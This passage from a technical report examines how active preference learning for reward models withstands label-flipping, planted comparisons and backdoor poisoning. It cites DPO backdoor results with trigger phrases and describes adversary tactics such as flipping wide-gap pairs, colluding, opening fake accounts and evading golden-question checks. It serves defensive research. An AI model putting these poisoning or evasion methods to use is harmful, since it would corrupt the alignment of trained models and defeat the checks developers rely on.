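The results for changing preferences come closest to showing amplification. Both active learners were ahead of the random learner before the change, so when they were level with it or behind it afterwards, the change had hurt them more. In the most drastic case, Keswani and colleagues replaced the person's feature weights with new random ones. About half the earlier answers would then contradict the new preferences, so a change at question 20 would leave the learner with about ten wrong labels, all from the period when it was deciding what to ask next.

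This resembles an attack on the first labels, but it is milder because nobody chose the outdated answers to do harm. It is also harsher in one respect, since every early answer came from the old preferences, whereas a dishonest annotator would usually supply only a few of the first 20.

The two noise results are hard to compare because Keswani and colleagues describe both kinds of noise with a parameter $\sigma$, but the same value produces very different amounts of error. Random error added to the difference in value has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Variation in the feature weights produces an error of $\sigma\lVert z\rVert/\sqrt d$, where $z$ is the difference between the two cases' features and $d$ is the number of features. If features take whole-number values from 1 to 10 with equal probability, this is about $4\sigma$ for a typical pair. The active learners may therefore have lost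 their lead partly because of the amount of noise, and not only because of its source.

### Chosen flips and random flips

A dishonest annotator who receives random questions can't choose which labels to flip, but an acquisition rule might send them the questions an attacker would have chosen. The extra damage from chosen flips, compared with random ones, therefore suggests how much damage a badly matched acquisition rule could add.

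*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) compared chosen and random label flips in DPO, using 42,537 harmlessness comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. The attacker first trained a model on the clean data, then flipped the labels on the pairs furthest from a tie, those with the largest implicit reward gap in favour of the honest winner.

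Most of their tests were backdoor attacks, in which the attacker also added a trigger phrase to each poisoned prompt. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data. The score is how much more harmful the responses were when the trigger was present, as measured by a reward model trained on clean data.

| Share of labels flipped | Random pairs | Widest gaps |
|---|---|---|
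| 0.1% | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 4.26 | 5.80 |

Dividing the score for chosen flips by the score for random flips gives about 31 when 0.5% of labels are flipped and 1.4 when 5% are. The ratio of 31 is high mostly because random flips scored near zero at 0.5%. Comparing how many flips of each kind produce the same effect is more informative. By this score, flipping 1% of labels, on the pairs with the widest gaps, did about as much as flipping 4% at random. When GPT-4 rated the responses, flipping 0.5% this way matched flipping 4% at random. Choosing the pairs therefore made each flip four to eight times as effective.

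The advantage was smaller for attacks without a trigger, which are closer to what a dishonest annotator could do. Flipping a chosen 25% of labels had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random, so each chosen flip had about twice the effect of a random one.

Pathmanathan and colleagues showed that an attacker can gain a lot by choosing pairs far from a tie. They did not test flips on near-ties, so their results don't show that near-ties are the safest pairs. One reason for the attacker's gain may be that pairs with wide gaps need long difference vectors, which make each flip shift the gradient further. APL seeks wide gaps, so a dishonest annotator might get some of this advantage without choosing the pairs.

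The advantage depends on knowing the model. The top 0.5% of pairs for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. Llama 2's top pairs had almost no overlap with those of either model.

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied attackers who want a reward model to favour or reject a particular response. The simplest attack flips labels on comparisons that involve responses similar to the target. In a dataset about the safety of language-model responses, the best attack succeeded every time with 0.3% of labels flipped. A language model trained with a poisoned reward model chose the target response 93% of the time when 1% of labels were flipped and 99% of the time when 5% were flipped, compared with less than 1% without an attack.

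These figures compare an attack with no attack, so they don't show how much choosing which labels to flip contributed. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of damage, because the reward model's test accuracy hardly changed even though the attack succeeded completely. An amplification ratio based on test accuracy would divide one number near zero by another.

Wu and colleagues attribute the attack's success to near-duplicates in the dataset. Many responses were similar to the target, so the attacker had many useful labels to flip. An active learner that avoids near-duplicates would collect fewer labels about the target, so the attacker would have fewer to flip but also fewer honest ones to outvote.

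More recent attacks have produced similar results. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) had a training platform flip labels only on comparisons related to hate speech. Flipping all of those labels lowered one reward model's overall accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. Flipping half of them lowered the second model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

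*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) gives a method for reducing the number of label flips in an existing attack while keeping its effect. The method works best when the dataset is much larger than the number of features in the reward model. In a large dataset, many sets of flips have difference vectors with nearly the same sum, so they have nearly the same effect on a linear model. An older attack may therefore have used more flips than necessary.

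### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared active and random selection on preference data while an attacker chose which labels to flip. Miller, Hu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a classifier, but their attack planted points whose labels were all correct. Random selection withstood that attack but ended up less accurate than strategies that mixed two selection rules.

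Researchers could build the experiment from existing parts. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, includes query selection at random, by ensemble disagreement and by entropy. They could replace its error-prone simulated annotator with a strong adversary. For language models, they could adapt the setup of Zhao and Jun, who compared selection rules on Anthropic's human preference data, with 50 new labels per round and 50 repeated runs.

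Active selection may have only a small advantage over random selection when labels are clean. Oh and colleagues found little gain from APL, and in *LEMUR* (2026), which trains simulated robots on preferences about several goals, entropy-based selection was only modestly better than random. If the advantage is that small, a little extra damage from malicious labels could make active selection the worse choice.

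A fair experiment would need these controls:

- Every run uses the same candidate pool, starting labels and batch size, and researchers tune the training settings separately for each selection rule.
- Researchers test clean labels, random flips and flips by a strong adversary under both active and random selection.
- The adversary plans a separate attack against each learner. Reusing an attack designed for the active learner would make random selection look safer than it is.
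- Researchers repeat the attack with flips allowed only on near-ties, only on wide gaps or only on pairs with high leverage.
- The active rules include some that favour near-ties, some that favour leverage and at least one that favours wide gaps.
- Researchers calculate the ratio with the number of flips, the share of flips and clean accuracy held equal in turn.
- In one set of runs, the learner asks the questions from the clean active run in their original order, whatever the answers. Comparing these runs with the ordinary poisoned ones shows how much harm comes from flips that change later questions.
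- Some runs begin with trusted labels, while others let the adversary corrupt the first ones.
- The results include accuracy on honest labels, the reward lost through worse choices, and how often the attacker achieves the intended goal.
- Some annotators are simulated, so that researchers know the true rewards. In a real dataset, the recorded label may itself be a minority opinion.

Fifty runs may be too few to detect a small amount of extra damage. Uy measured the advantage of active selection on MAGIC to within about 0.6 points using 100 paired runs. With 50 runs, the margin would be about 0.9 points. Extra damage is the difference between the advantage with clean labels and the advantage with poisoned labels, so its margin would be about 1.3 points if the two varied independently. The experiment would then easily detect the 4 points of extra damage in the invented example, but it could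 miss 1 point, which would be enough to cancel most of the advantage Uy measured on clean labels.

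## Does randomizing the questions help?

A learner can combine active and random selection by choosing some of its questions at random. This can uncover regions where the model is wrongly confident, make the questions harder to predict, and give the developer an unbiased sample of the pool for checking the model. Unpredictability does not protect against the strong adversary, who acts after seeing each comparison.

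### Reserving some questions for uniform sampling

The simplest way to randomize is to draw a fixed share of the questions uniformly from the pool and pick the rest with the usual acquisition rule. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, point out that every item then has some chance of being selected, whatever the acquisition rule.

In the earlier example, a learner stops asking medical questions after a few early lies. Suppose those questions make up 2% of the pool. If 100 of the learner's 1,000 questions are drawn uniformly at random, about two of them will be medical, with a 13% chance that none will be. If 300 are drawn this way, that chance falls to 0.2%. One or two honest answers would contradict the model's confident predictions, so they would have nearly full weight in the logistic loss. They may not outweigh the lies, but they may lower the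 model's confidence enough for the acquisition rule to select more medical questions.

The developer can also use the 100 uniform labels as an audit by comparing them with the model's predictions before training on them. If 20 of the 100 labels differ from the predictions, the estimated disagreement rate is 20%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The audit would still provide little information about the medical topic, because only two of the comparisons cover it. A dishonest annotator who answers 5% of the questions would also supply about five of the audit labels, so trusted annotators should answer the audit questions if possible.

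Questions chosen uniformly at random can also expose some liars, because reversed answers are easier to detect on typical comparisons than on very close ones. An annotator who answers 50 questions would get about five random ones, which may be enough to identify someone who reverses every answer. But annotators can often tell which comparisons are easy, so a careful liar could answer those honestly and lie only on the close ones.

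Choosing 10% of the questions uniformly at random does little to make the learner unpredictable, because an attacker who knows the acquisition rule can still predict the other 90%.

### Sampling by a softened score

Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, randomize the whole ranking. Learners often select a batch by taking the $K$ items with the highest scores. But each new label changes the model, so the scores become outdated before the batch is finished. Kirsch and colleagues add random noise to the scores before ranking them, which amounts to sampling without replacement from one of these distributions:

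$$\text{softmax: } e^{\beta s},\qquad \text{power: } s^{\beta},\qquad \text{soft-rank: } r^{-\beta}.$$

Here $s$ is an item's score, $r$ is its rank (1 for the highest score), and each expression is proportional to the chance of selection. At $\beta=0$ selection is uniform, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches ordinary top-$K$ selection.

This randomness takes little compute and can improve learning. Choosing 100 images this way from a pool of 10,000 took 0.2 seconds, the same as taking the top 100. BatchBALD, which scores whole batches jointly, took about 5,400 seconds. Kirsch and colleagues found that randomized selection outperformed top-$K$ selection and concluded that there was no reason to use top-$K$ batches in practice. They did not test their method against an attacker.

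A softened score makes individual choices less predictable, but may not restore coverage. In the earlier information-gain example, one comparison was worth 0.71 bits and the other 0.0003, so power sampling with $\beta=1$ is about 2,400 times as likely to draw the first. If every model in the ensemble has learned the same falsehood about medical answers, comparisons of those answers also have almost no information gain, and power sampling will still rarely draw them. Soft-rank sampling does better. With $\beta=1$ and a pool of 10,000, even the lowest-ranked comparison has about a tenth of the chance it would have under uniform selection on the first draw.

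The amount of randomness can change during training. *PowerEvaluationBALD* (2021) suggests gradually changing the exponent, which could help a learner that starts without labels. Gupta and colleagues link the randomness to the model's uncertainty, measured by how much its predictions vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off. Selection is nearly uniform at first and becomes more focused as the model grows more certain. This limits how far the first few labels can steer later questions, but lies that make the model falsely certain would end the random phase early.

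### Switching between acquisition rules

Miller, Hu and colleagues tested a learner that switched randomly between two rules for choosing which point to have labelled, as a defence against their planting attack. With probability $p$ it chose the point with the highest expected utility, meaning the one whose label should leave the classifier most confident about the other points while still fitting the known labels. Otherwise it chose the point nearest the classifier's boundary.

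Under attack, test error fell as $p$ rose from 0.25 to 0.75, both on the two-dimensional problem and on handwritten digits. Without an attack, changing $p$ within that range made little difference. Choosing queries by expected utility alone also resisted the attack, but it drew too many points from one class and learned a worse boundary. The occasional boundary queries corrected this imbalance.

However, the test favoured the defence because in each round the attacker planted the boundary point with the lowest expected utility, which the second rule was unlikely to select. An attacker who knew about the switch could look for points that rank highly under both rules. Miller, Hu and colleagues say that the mixture would also work if annotators mislabelled the planted points, but they tested only correct labels, with ten trials per strategy.

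A preference learner could switch between smallest-margin and D-optimal selection. A planted pair of near-paraphrases would rank highly under smallest-margin selection but very low under D-optimal selection. A pair of very different responses with equal predicted rewards could rank highly under both.

### Planted comparisons still get through

Suppose an attacker plants 50 comparisons in a pool of 10,000, as in the ALA image attack, and the planted comparisons have the 50 highest scores. The table gives the expected number of planted comparisons that a learner selects in its first 100 questions.

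| Selection rule | Planted comparisons selected |
|---|---|
| Highest scores only | 50 |
| 10% uniform, the rest by highest score | 50 |
| 75% uniform, the rest by highest score | 25 |
| Soft-rank with $\beta=1$ | 26 |
| Uniform only | 0.5 |

Choosing 10% of the questions uniformly at random makes no difference, because the other 90 questions are still enough to include all 50 planted comparisons. Even choosing 75% this way may only delay their selection. If one planted comparison keeps the top score, the learner still has a 94% chance of selecting it within ten questions. The delay helps if the score falls before then, as seems to have happened with ALA's leftover images.

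### Keeping every hypothesis in play

Chen and colleagues use randomization to protect a learner from early corruption. Their learner sees a stream of $n$ unlabelled items and decides whether to ask about each one as it arrives. In every round, the attacker can shift the label probabilities. The total corruption $C$ is the sum of each round's largest shift, including rounds in which the learner doesn't ask. In the published version, the attacker can react to everything that has happened so far but not to the next item, so it is weaker than the strong adversary.

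Robust CAL keeps a version space, the set of hypotheses it hasn't ruled out. At scheduled checks, it discards any hypothesis whose measured error rate exceeds the lowest measured rate by more than a shrinking margin. Like a binary search, it can permanently eliminate the right answer.

Chen and colleagues prove this with an example in which a small amount of corruption is enough. In a numerical version, 64% of items are exact ties, 1% are rare items with a clear answer, and 35% are easy. Hypotheses A and B agree on the easy items and disagree on everything else, and only A is right about the rare ones. Neither can do better than chance on the ties, so their true error rates are 32% for A and 33% for B.

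The attacker shifts the labels on the ties from an even split to about 53–47 in B's favour. This changes only about 2% of all labels, but the measured error rates become 34% for A and 31% for B, and Robust CAL eventually discards A. Even if the attacker then stops, the learner still gets every rare item wrong, whereas a learner that labelled everything would recover once it had enough honest labels. Here false labels on close comparisons cause lasting mistakes on comparisons with clear answers.

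A wider margin fixes this example without randomization. Chen and colleagues widen the margin by half the share of items on which the two hypotheses disagree. A and B disagree on 65% of items, so the margin grows by 32.5 percentage points, which is easily enough to keep A. The guarantee holds if, at every check, the corruption so far is at most one eighth of the number of items seen. An attacker who corrupts nearly all the early labels and then stops can still defeat the method.

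CALruption, their main algorithm, never discards a hypothesis. It works as follows:

1. Divide the stream into epochs, each four times as long as the one before, and start by asking about every item.
2. In later epochs, ask about each item with its own probability $q$. Divide each hypothesis's recorded mistakes by $q$ to make up for the items that the learner skipped.
3. At the end of an epoch, estimate the difference in error rate between every two hypotheses, using an average that resists extreme values. From these differences, estimate how far each hypothesis falls short of the best one.
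4. Sort the hypotheses into nested layers, where layer $i$ contains all those with an estimated gap of at most $2^{-i}$.
5. Set new query probabilities. If two hypotheses disagree on a share $\rho$ of items, and $k$ is the deepest layer that contains both, they call for a probability of $\rho\,4^{k-l}$ in epoch $l$. Each item gets the highest probability that any two hypotheses disagreeing about it call for.

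Suppose two hypotheses disagree on 20% of items as the fifth epoch begins. If both are in layer 4, the learner has at least a 5% chance of asking about any item they disagree on. If one is only in layer 1, the pair guarantees only a 0.08% chance. The learner therefore rarely requests labels to test a hypothesis that looks bad, but one that looks bad because of early lies can still recover.

With enough unlabelled items, CALruption's error rate exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most

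$$\varepsilon+\frac{24C}{n},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the target excess error. If the corruption amounts to 0.1% of the stream, it adds at most 2.4 percentage points. The extra labels needed are of order $C$, ignoring logarithmic factors, provided that hypotheses with similar error rates do not disagree too widely.

Chen and colleagues give a tighter bound for a learner that labels everything. Its corruption term is $8R^*C/n$, where $R^*$ is the best hypothesis's error rate, or 0.16 points with $R^*=20\%$. This figure and CALruption's are both upper bounds, so the ratio of 15 between them is not a measured amplification. CALruption's term shrinks to $24R^*C/n$, or 0.48 points, if corruption stays below one thirty-second of the items in every epoch.

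CALruption is therefore most useful against a burst of early lies. If a dishonest annotator reverses 5% of answers throughout, its general bound allows an extra 120 percentage points of error, which guarantees nothing because error can't exceed 100%. Robust CAL with the wider margin still has a guarantee, because 5% is below its limit of one eighth.

CALruption is also impractical for language models. It compares every pair of hypotheses, so 1,000 hypotheses require about 500,000 comparisons. A linear model with 20 features and only ten possible weights per feature has $10^{20}$ hypotheses. The constants in the proof require billions of unlabelled items to get within 5 percentage points of the best of 1,000 hypotheses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is computationally inefficient and leave open whether it needs so many unlabelled items.

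### When one lie counts twenty times

CALruption divides by $q$ to correct for uneven selection, a technique called importance weighting. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) describes the usual streaming version, in which the learner asks about an item with probability $q$ and weights its label by $1/q$.

Suppose a learner has a pool of 1,000 comparisons, 100 of them close. It queries all the close ones and each of the other 900 with probability 0.05, which yields about 45 more labels. Without weights, the close comparisons would supply 69% of the training data, though they are only 10% of the pool. Weighting each of the 45 other labels by 20 makes them represent all 900 comparisons.

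A flip on one of those 45 labels also counts 20 times, so in a linear model it shifts the gradient by $v/q$ instead of $v$. If the difference vectors have equal length, a flip on a rarely queried comparison shifts the gradient 20 times as far as a flip on a close one. The usual claim about close comparisons fails here too.

An attacker's gain depends on when they act. If they falsify labels before selection, a flip on a rarely queried comparison has a 5% chance of reaching the learner and then counts 20 times, so on average it has no more effect than a flip on a close comparison. A dishonest annotator who answers a random 5% of the queries controls 5% of the total weight on average, but that share has a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 1.8 if the learner had chosen the same number of comparisons uniformly. The strong adversary gains most because it can wait for rarely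 queried comparisons. With ten flips, it can control 20% of the total weight, compared with 7% if all 145 labels counted equally.

The simplest remedy is a floor on $q$. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.20 in this example limits the weight to 5, but increases the expected number of labels from 45 to 180 for the 900 comparisons. Mixing in uniform selection has a similar effect under a fixed budget. If a share $\rho$ of the selection is uniform, no label can count more than $1/\rho$ times what it would count under uniform selection alone. The limit is 10 times for a 10% share and 1.3 times for a 75% share.

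Rarely queried items can inflate an estimate's variance even if everyone is honest. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) studies estimates that combine a model's predictions with a limited number of labels. An item's contribution to the variance is roughly its squared prediction error divided by its query probability, so it is largest where the model is confidently wrong. For example, an item with a squared error of 1 and a query probability of 1% contributes 100. Averaging that probability with a uniform 10% raises it to 5.5% and cuts the contribution to about 18.

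Active selection did worse than uniform selection on post-election survey data with poorly estimated uncertainty, and a mixture of the two did better than either. Li, Zrnic and Candès prove that the best mixture is never worse than uniform selection in large samples, if the learner can estimate the model's errors accurately. The method assumes honest labels, but an attacker might distort the labels used to estimate those errors.

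The best share of uniform selection can be large. In a simulation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), a procedure for choosing the mixture of uniform and active selection gave uniform selection a median weight of 75% when the active rule was uncertainty sampling. The simulation aimed to estimate an odds ratio, so the best share for training a reward model may differ.

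Robust averaging limits the influence of large values after the labels arrive. The Catoni estimator, which CALruption uses to compare hypotheses, replaces the ordinary average of values $X_i$ with the number $z$ that solves

$$\sum_i\psi\big(\alpha(X_i-z)\big)=0,\qquad \psi(y)=\ln\!\big(1+y+\tfrac12y^2\big)\ \text{for } y\ge0,$$

with $\psi(-y)=-\psi(y)$ and a scaling constant $\alpha$. Small deviations count almost in full, but a scaled deviation of 20 counts as only 5.4. A lie with a weight of 20 then pulls the estimate less. An honest label with the same weight also pulls less, however, even if it comes from a region where the model is confidently wrong and badly needs correcting.

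A developer can avoid the $1/q$ problem by leaving the weights out of training, which may cost little with neural networks. Farquhar and colleagues derived weights for a learner that selects from a fixed pool without replacement, where plain $1/q$ weights don't fully remove the bias. If the learner labels $M$ of $N$ items and chooses the $m$th with probability $q_m$, that label's weight is

$$1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right).$$

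Under uniform selection, every label gets a weight of 1. If the learner plans to label 1,000 of 10,000 items, and the first item it chose was a tenth as likely to be chosen as under uniform selection, that item's label gets a weight of 9.1.

These weights improved linear regression but slightly reduced the accuracy of small neural networks on handwritten digits. Farquhar and colleagues explain that active learning overrepresents difficult items, which makes the model's error look larger, while overfitting makes it look smaller. In the neural networks the two biases partly cancelled, so removing the first made the model worse. A large reward model may behave the same way, but a linear head on frozen features could benefit from weighting if it has enough labels to avoid overfitting.

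Farquhar and colleagues still recommend the weights for evaluating a finished model, where overfitting is no longer a concern. But with the weights, a lie about a rarely selected comparison could distort the evaluation. If some annotators may be malicious, a uniform audit sample is safer because every label counts equally.

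## When is it worth asking several annotators about the same pair?

A second annotator can expose a lie that would go unnoticed with a single label, but the second label could have gone to a new pair. Asking again is most worthwhile when the model is unsure, honest people would agree, and a false label would change the model a lot.

### What a majority vote removes

Suppose 5% of annotators are malicious and always vote for the less popular response, and the developer assigns annotators to pairs at random. If all honest people agree, a single label is wrong 5% of the time. Three votes go wrong only if at least two of the three annotators are malicious, which has probability

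$$3(0.05)^2(0.95)+(0.05)^3\approx0.007,$$

or 0.7%. With five votes it is 0.1%. The table adds honest disagreement.

| Honest annotators who prefer the popular response | Wrong with one label | Wrong with three votes | Wrong with five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 10% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 34% | 26% | 21% |
| 55% | 48% | 47% | 46% |

Asking several annotators barely helps with the pair that splits annotators 55–45. Even with no attacker, the majority of three votes matches the majority view only 57% of the time, compared with 55% for a single vote. Reaching 95% would take about 270 votes.

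Majority voting can also increase an attacker's influence on a close pair, because it magnifies small shifts around 50:50. If honest annotators split 55–45, the malicious 5% raise the chance of a wrong result by 2.8 percentage points with one label, 4.1 with three votes and 5.1 with five. Majority voting also distorts the learned reward. If 70% of people prefer a response, it wins 78% of three-person votes, so a model trained on the results would learn a reward gap of 1.29 instead of 0.85.

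Training on every vote separately avoids both problems but leaves the lies in the data. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, tested a version that keeps both labels of a split item and weights them. When each label was right only 60% of the time, this method did at least as well as majority voting and usually better. At 80% it had no advantage. A developer could use the majority label where the votes are nearly unanimous and keep all the votes where they split.

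For a fixed number of labels, majority voting protects against liars assigned to pairs at random, but not against a strong adversary who can pick which votes to change. With 1,000 single labels and 20 flips, this adversary corrupts 2% of the pairs. If the developer instead collects three votes on each of 333 pairs, the adversary needs two flips per pair and corrupts ten pairs, which is 3%. Five votes on each of 200 pairs also give 3%. These figures assume the honest votes are unanimous. If they split two to one, a single flip is enough to change the majority.

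### Where to spend the extra labels

A developer can start with one label per pair and buy more only where a lie would matter:

1. Ask one randomly assigned annotator about each selected pair.
2. Refit the model and calculate how far it would move if each label were reversed. In a linear reward model this depends mainly on leverage.
3. Ask a second annotator about the pairs with the most influence. If the two agree, stop.
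4. If they disagree, ask two more. Stop if one response now leads by two votes. If the vote is 2–2, treat the disagreement as honest and keep all four votes.

If honest people agree and 5% of annotators are malicious, these steps use 2.2 labels per checked pair on average and accept the wrong answer 0.3% of the time. That is fewer labels and fewer errors than three votes on every pair.

A 2–2 split happens 0.9% of the time on such a pair and 25% of the time on a pair that honest people split 55–45. The last step treats a 2–2 split as honest disagreement because it is about 27 times as likely on the contested pair. The steps still miss many contested pairs, since the first two votes match about half the time even at 55–45.

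To compare ways of allocating 1,000 labels, suppose again that honest people agree on every pair and 5% of annotators lie. Suppose also that a tenth of the pairs have high influence, and that a wrong answer does 10 units of harm on one of those pairs and 1 unit on any other. The last column is per 1,000 pairs because each wrong answer changes a model more when the model is fitted to fewer pairs.

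| Plan | Pairs covered | Wrong, high influence | Wrong, other pairs | Harm per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 1,000 | 5.0 | 45 | 95 |
| Three votes per pair | 333 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Extra labels by influence | 894 | 0.2 | 40 | 48 |

Collecting extra votes only on high-influence pairs halves the harm and reduces the number of pairs labeled by 11%. Collecting three votes on every pair cuts the harm by 85%, but reduces the number of pairs by two thirds. Targeting helps more when influence is more unequal. If a wrong answer on a high-influence pair did 50 units of harm, targeting would remove 80% of the total harm with the same 11% loss of pairs. If all pairs had equal influence, targeting would be no better than checking random pairs.

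Extra labels are worth most early in training, before leverage evens out and while a lie can still steer later questions.

The developer could also ask about a different pair that tests the same feature. In a linear model, an honest label on that pair offsets a malicious one about as well as a repeat does, and it may also teach the model something new. The advantage of a repeat is that the developer can see when annotators disagree on the same pair, discard the outvoted label and note who gave it.

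### Relabelling against labelling something new

Results from ordinary classification differ on whether repeated labels are worth their cost, mostly because the experiments used different noise levels, models and budgets. Sheng and colleagues trained decision trees on 12 datasets with simulated labelling errors. On a dataset of mushrooms, when labels were right 60% of the time, relabelling a fixed set of 100 examples worked better than labelling new ones. Labelling new examples worked better when labels were right 80% of the time and the fixed set had 50 examples, because relabelling soon gave the learner nearly perfect labels on too few mushrooms.

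They also tested ways of choosing which examples to relabel. Every example started with three labels, each with a 60% chance of being correct. The figures are average accuracy over the 12 datasets.

| How the learner picks examples to relabel | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each in turn | 73.7% |
| Where the votes leave the answer uncertain | 76.4% |
| Where the model is uncertain | 78.8% |
| Where both are uncertain | 79.5% |

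A simpler method, relabelling wherever the votes are most evenly split, did worse in the long run than taking each example in turn. Sheng and colleagues explain that it uses most of its labels on a few examples. It keeps relabelling an example with a 600–400 vote, even though the answer is nearly certain if annotators are 60% accurate, and passes over one with three matching votes, which could easily be wrong. Their better measure is the probability that the leading answer is wrong, calculated from a uniform prior. This is 31% after a 2–1 vote, 6% after 3–0 and almost zero after 600–400.

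That measure would still waste labels on preferences. Every example in these experiments had a correct answer, so enough votes always settled it. More votes can't settle a pair on which honest annotators are evenly split, so the steps above stop at four.

In *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) found that relabelling is often a poor default. They trained logistic regression on 12 datasets with simulated workers who were right 55% of the time, and stopped asking about an item once one answer had a majority. Relabelling beat labelling each item once on five of the datasets, all with 100 or more features. In further simulations, it helped flexible models such as decision trees more than linear ones, because a flexible model can fit individual false labels. It helped most when workers were moderately accurate (around 65% to 75%).

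In Lin, Mausam and Weld's experiments, larger budgets favoured labelling new items. With decision trees, labelling each item once became better than relabelling at about 60,000 labels when workers were 75% accurate, and at about 4,000 when they were 55% accurate. The flexibility of large reward models and the moderate accuracy suggested by typical annotator agreement both favour repeat labels, while the size of many preference datasets favours new pairs. But the experiments picked items at random and gave every worker the same error rate, so these thresholds don't transfer directly to active learning with a malicious annotator.

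*Re-Active Learning* (2016) studies active selection when the learner can choose between labelling a new item and relabelling an old one. Ordinary uncertainty sampling fails in this setting. If the item nearest the decision boundary already has several matching labels, another label rarely changes the model, so the learner keeps selecting the same item.

Their alternative, impact sampling, is a precedent for allocating labels according to how much they could influence the model. It retrains the model with each possible answer for an item and counts how many predictions change. Two adjustments improved it. The first scores an item by the answer that would change the most predictions instead of by the average across answers, which also suits a developer who expects some annotators to lie. The second applies to items where a single new vote can't change the majority. It calculates the effect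 of reversing the majority and divides it by the number of new votes needed to do so.

With 90 features, 25% of labels wrong at random and a budget of 1,000 labels, the best version of impact sampling beat every other method tested. It also did well on a language task with real crowd labels, but it took about 26 seconds to choose each label. Choosing all 1,000 took more than seven hours, compared with 210 seconds for uncertainty sampling. A linear head on a frozen network avoids most of that computation, since the inverse Hessian gives the effect of each flip without retraining.

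### How many annotators per pair in practice

Preference training commonly uses one label per pair. MultiPref has four annotations per comparison, and *ResponseRank* (2025) draws one at random to simulate typical RLHF data collection.

Research on evaluation data often recommends many more raters per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied how to divide a fixed budget between items and raters, and found that more than ten raters per item, within a total of 1,000 ratings, could be enough to compare two models reliably. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that in some cases as many as 100 responses per item gave more reproducible results than fewer did.

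The best number of annotators per pair depends on what the developer measures. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), Pandita, Welty and colleagues simulated evaluations from a dataset of toxic comments. One rating per comment was best for measuring accuracy against the most common answer, while measures of how closely a model matched the whole spread of answers often needed ten or more. Treating each rating as independent also underestimated how many ratings were needed. When the simulations accounted for the same people rating whole batches of comments, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

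*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), however, found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. All of these studies used honest raters to compare finished models, so they provide little evidence about how many labels a reward model needs under attack.

Some projects already vary the number of votes per item. *Q-Eval-100K* (2025), a dataset of ratings for generated images and videos, used an average of at least 3 raters for training items and 12 for test items because its developers judged the recommended 15 too expensive. Five experts reviewed any item with a perfect score. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) stopped asking about an image once confidence in the estimated answer was high enough. With a budget of 15,000 labels, this method labeled about 23% more images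 in one simulated setting and about 50% more in another.

### Collusion and fake accounts

Malicious annotators can do better than the 0.7% figure by getting onto the same pairs. Agreeing on an answer in advance doesn't help them, because the figure already assumes they always vote the same way. Suppose 5 of 100 annotators collude, each annotator gives ten labels, and every pair gets three votes. Random assignment puts two or more colluders on about two of the 333 pairs. If annotators can choose their own tasks, the colluders can place their 50 votes two to a pair and decide the majority on 25 pairs. The developer should assign annotators only after selecting the pairs, and shouldn't let them browse or skip tasks freely.

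Fake accounts let an annotator get around the rule that each person votes once. One liar among 20 annotators can never win a vote among three different people. If that liar opens four more accounts, 5 of the 24 accounts are malicious, and the liar wins about 10% of three-account votes. Bressan and colleagues' method finds fake accounts through their limited links to real ones. Annotation accounts may have no such links, so a developer would need identity checks or limits on new accounts.

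Language models used as annotators can make the same mistakes without colluding. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) examines how correlated errors reduce the value of panels of model judges. Asking one model the same question three times is an extreme case, because it may repeat the same mistake.

### Hidden test questions

Developers can check annotators by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that these questions must look like ordinary tasks and have near-certain answers, which rules out pairs that split people 50:50. They picked the pairs on which a reward model was most confident. On most of the six preference datasets they used, the model's predictions for the 10% of pairs it was most confident about matched the human label more than 90% of the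 time.

In a test with 90 annotators, these questions separated good annotators from poor ones better than obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using a few tens to a hundred of these questions, because annotators can attack a system that has too few.

Test questions were meant to catch careless annotators, and a deliberate liar is harder to catch. An annotator who reverses a random 10% of answers has a 35% chance of getting ten test questions right. One who lies only about medicine always passes if none of the questions are medical. Smallest-margin selection also makes test questions easier to spot, because a pair with an obvious winner stands out among near-ties.

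If the reward model that picks the questions has itself learned false labels, honest annotators would fail those questions. Trusted people should confirm the answers, and developers should be slow to discard data over a few failures. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgments (16%) for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or abnormal behaviour.

### Defences built for liars

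*Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks* (Lin, Luley and Xiong, 2021) combines active selection with checks on the labellers. After each batch, the learner tests its model on a secret, trusted set. If accuracy drops by more than a threshold, three other labellers relabel the batch. The learner discards any item on which they disagree. If they all contradict the original label, the learner lowers its confidence in the person who gave it, and it examines that person more closely if the model also confidently contradicts the label.

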